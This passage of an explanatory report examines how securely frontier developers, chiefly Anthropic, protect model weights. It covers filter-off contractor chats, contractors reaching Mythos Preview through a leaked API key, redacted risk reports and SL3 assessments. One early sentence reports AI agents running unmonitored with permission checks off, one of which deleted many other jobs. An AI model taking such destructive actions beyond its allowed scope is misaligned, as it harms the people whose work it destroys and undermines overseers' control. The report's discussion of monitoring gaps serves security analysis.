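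Some failures also prevent the company from keeping a record of what happened. For eleven months, Anthropic let contractors use its models with the biological weapons filters off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of exchanges at 133 million. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. In another case, AI agents ran unmonitored, with their permission checks off, on computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed only because one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs.

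A thief can copy the weights without deleting anything. Developers presumably watch their weights more closely than their test transcripts, so they may notice a theft sooner than Anthropic noticed these failures. But a record without thefts means little unless the company says what it was monitoring and since when. The record is more informative if it includes failed attempts, how far each one got, and how long it went unnoticed.

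### Access, breaches and theft

News reports often use "breach" for events with very different consequences:

| Event | What the intruder gets | What the developer can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Its answers, for as long as the access lasts | Cancel the access | Contractors reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Breach of company systems | Messages, code or plans | Shut the intruder out, but not recover what they copied | A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 |
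| Theft of weights | The model itself | Very little | No frontier developer has publicly confirmed one |

The incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations don't belong in any of these rows, because nobody was stealing the model.

In the April case, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which was then available only to selected organisations. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not obtain any weights or customer data. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what may be the same case,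 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day its limited release began.

Anthropic reviewed its logs of the contractors' conversations. Mowshowitz worried most that someone might have used the access for distillation, which would have let them keep some of what the model could do.

The case is still relevant to weight security because someone trying to steal the weights might also get in through a supplier, as the contractors did. The two weeks also matter because, even with an egress limit of 100 gigabytes a day, that is long enough to copy 70% of a two-terabyte model.

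### Publishing evidence without helping thieves

Outsiders can't judge a developer's security without details, but the most informative details also help thieves. For example, a thief could keep each transfer just below the published size that sets off an alarm, or start with the sites listed as untested.

Anthropic deals with this by redacting parts of its reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten security controls but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. It also omits specific weaknesses in the monitoring of AI agents, because a future model might learn about them from search engines or training data. These are good reasons, but the public sees the controls without the caveats, so the published version will tend to make security look better than it is.

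One solution is for an outsider to read the full version and publish an opinion. Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is useful because Anthropic allowed redactions for commercial sensitivity as well as for safety, and an embarrassing security gap could count as commercially sensitive. METR again saw redacted passages and unpublished evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with the February 2026 report. However, that review covered automated research, not the security of the weights.

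Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust hadn't requested a review of the August report.

A developer can also publish a summary of a confidential test. "An independent firm found our security to be strong" is safe to publish but tells the reader almost nothing. This invented example is far more informative:

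*Twelve outside testers spent four months trying to copy a decoy file the size of our largest model, starting with a researcher's login. They got 3% of it out before our staff stopped them. The test covered three of the five sites that hold weights. We have 14 open exceptions to our access rules, and the oldest is seven months old.*

It gives a thief little help, because it doesn't identify the sites or the exceptions. Readers still have to trust the testers, whom the developer pays and might not hire again after a harsh report.

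Government assessors don't depend on the developer for their next contract, and they may know from secret sources how foreign states break into companies. But the government would learn how to get at the weights. Intelligence agencies also keep some software flaws secret for their own use, so a developer might reasonably want a guarantee that assessors would report every flaw they found.

### Anthropic's own assessment

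According to Anthropic's February report, ASL-3 is still not meant to stop insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights, including anyone who can request temporary access. It is also not meant to stop states that specifically target the company, or roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and states would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

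Most of the ten controls in the report were already in its 2025 account. Others limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. Staff with special privileges in the cloud have to log in again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive operations attempted from outside approved networks, even when the login is valid. These controls are obstacles for a criminal gang, but an insider working from an approved device on an approved network would pass both checks.

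*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* kept the same limits on which attackers the protections should stop. It says the company believes no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences, so its claim about itself deserves more weight than its claim about them.

Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. It keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. As the company checks its customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison.

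The August report also disclosed Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which was then Anthropic's strongest model on limited release. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment of this model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic still protected Model 2's weights only to ASL-3, even though it would be extremely bad if someone stole them.

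Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a security drive the company had begun in April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it.

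Blocking traffic by default is a substantial improvement. But Anthropic didn't say how many accounts still had access, so "fewer than before" could be well above or well below the limits in RAND's SL3 benchmark.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI has described its protections in more general terms. *OpenAI Warns Its New Models Pose High Security Risk* reports that the company relies on access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. A company at either SL2 or SL4 could truthfully say the same, because the description doesn't specify how strong any measure is or which attackers the measures are meant to stop.

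Google recommends security levels for future models, but outsiders can't infer from these recommendations what level its systems meet today. Amazon's detailed list of security measures is the company's own description, not the result of a test.

### The December 2026 report

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, said it couldn't verify the report and that neither company had immediately responded to its questions.

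Gupta's newspaper article, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, also quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who had studied the two companies' practices. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed to stop a state like China. Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together on the problem. In Gupta's account, Anthropic didn't say what level it had reached.

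Neither Reuters' account nor Gupta's identifies who assessed the companies or explains how they did it. An assessor might have used RAND's 2024 benchmark, its 262 newer controls or a general impression, and these could easily give different results for a company close to a level's threshold.

Anthropic's own reports support the claim about Anthropic. It says it can't yet stop insiders with access to the systems that process its weights. RAND's definition of SL3 includes defending against such insiders, so Anthropic was probably below SL3 in August, however good its defences against outside hackers were. OpenAI hasn't made a comparable public statement, so the claim about OpenAI depends much more on Rosen and the two unnamed sources.

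*Closing the AI Security Gap* had earlier judged frontier companies' security to be broadly equivalent to SL3, a slightly more generous estimate. The two estimates may not be independent, since outside assessors have to rely partly on what the companies say about themselves.

A company at SL3 is better defended against criminals and its own staff than one just below it, but SL3 isn't meant to stop a state. Rosen said stronger protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access, all of which could slow their research. She also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and security experts with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies "could do a lot more" and should be required to.

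Anthropic itself recommends roughly SL4 for models past its automated research threshold, which it had said in November that it had met.
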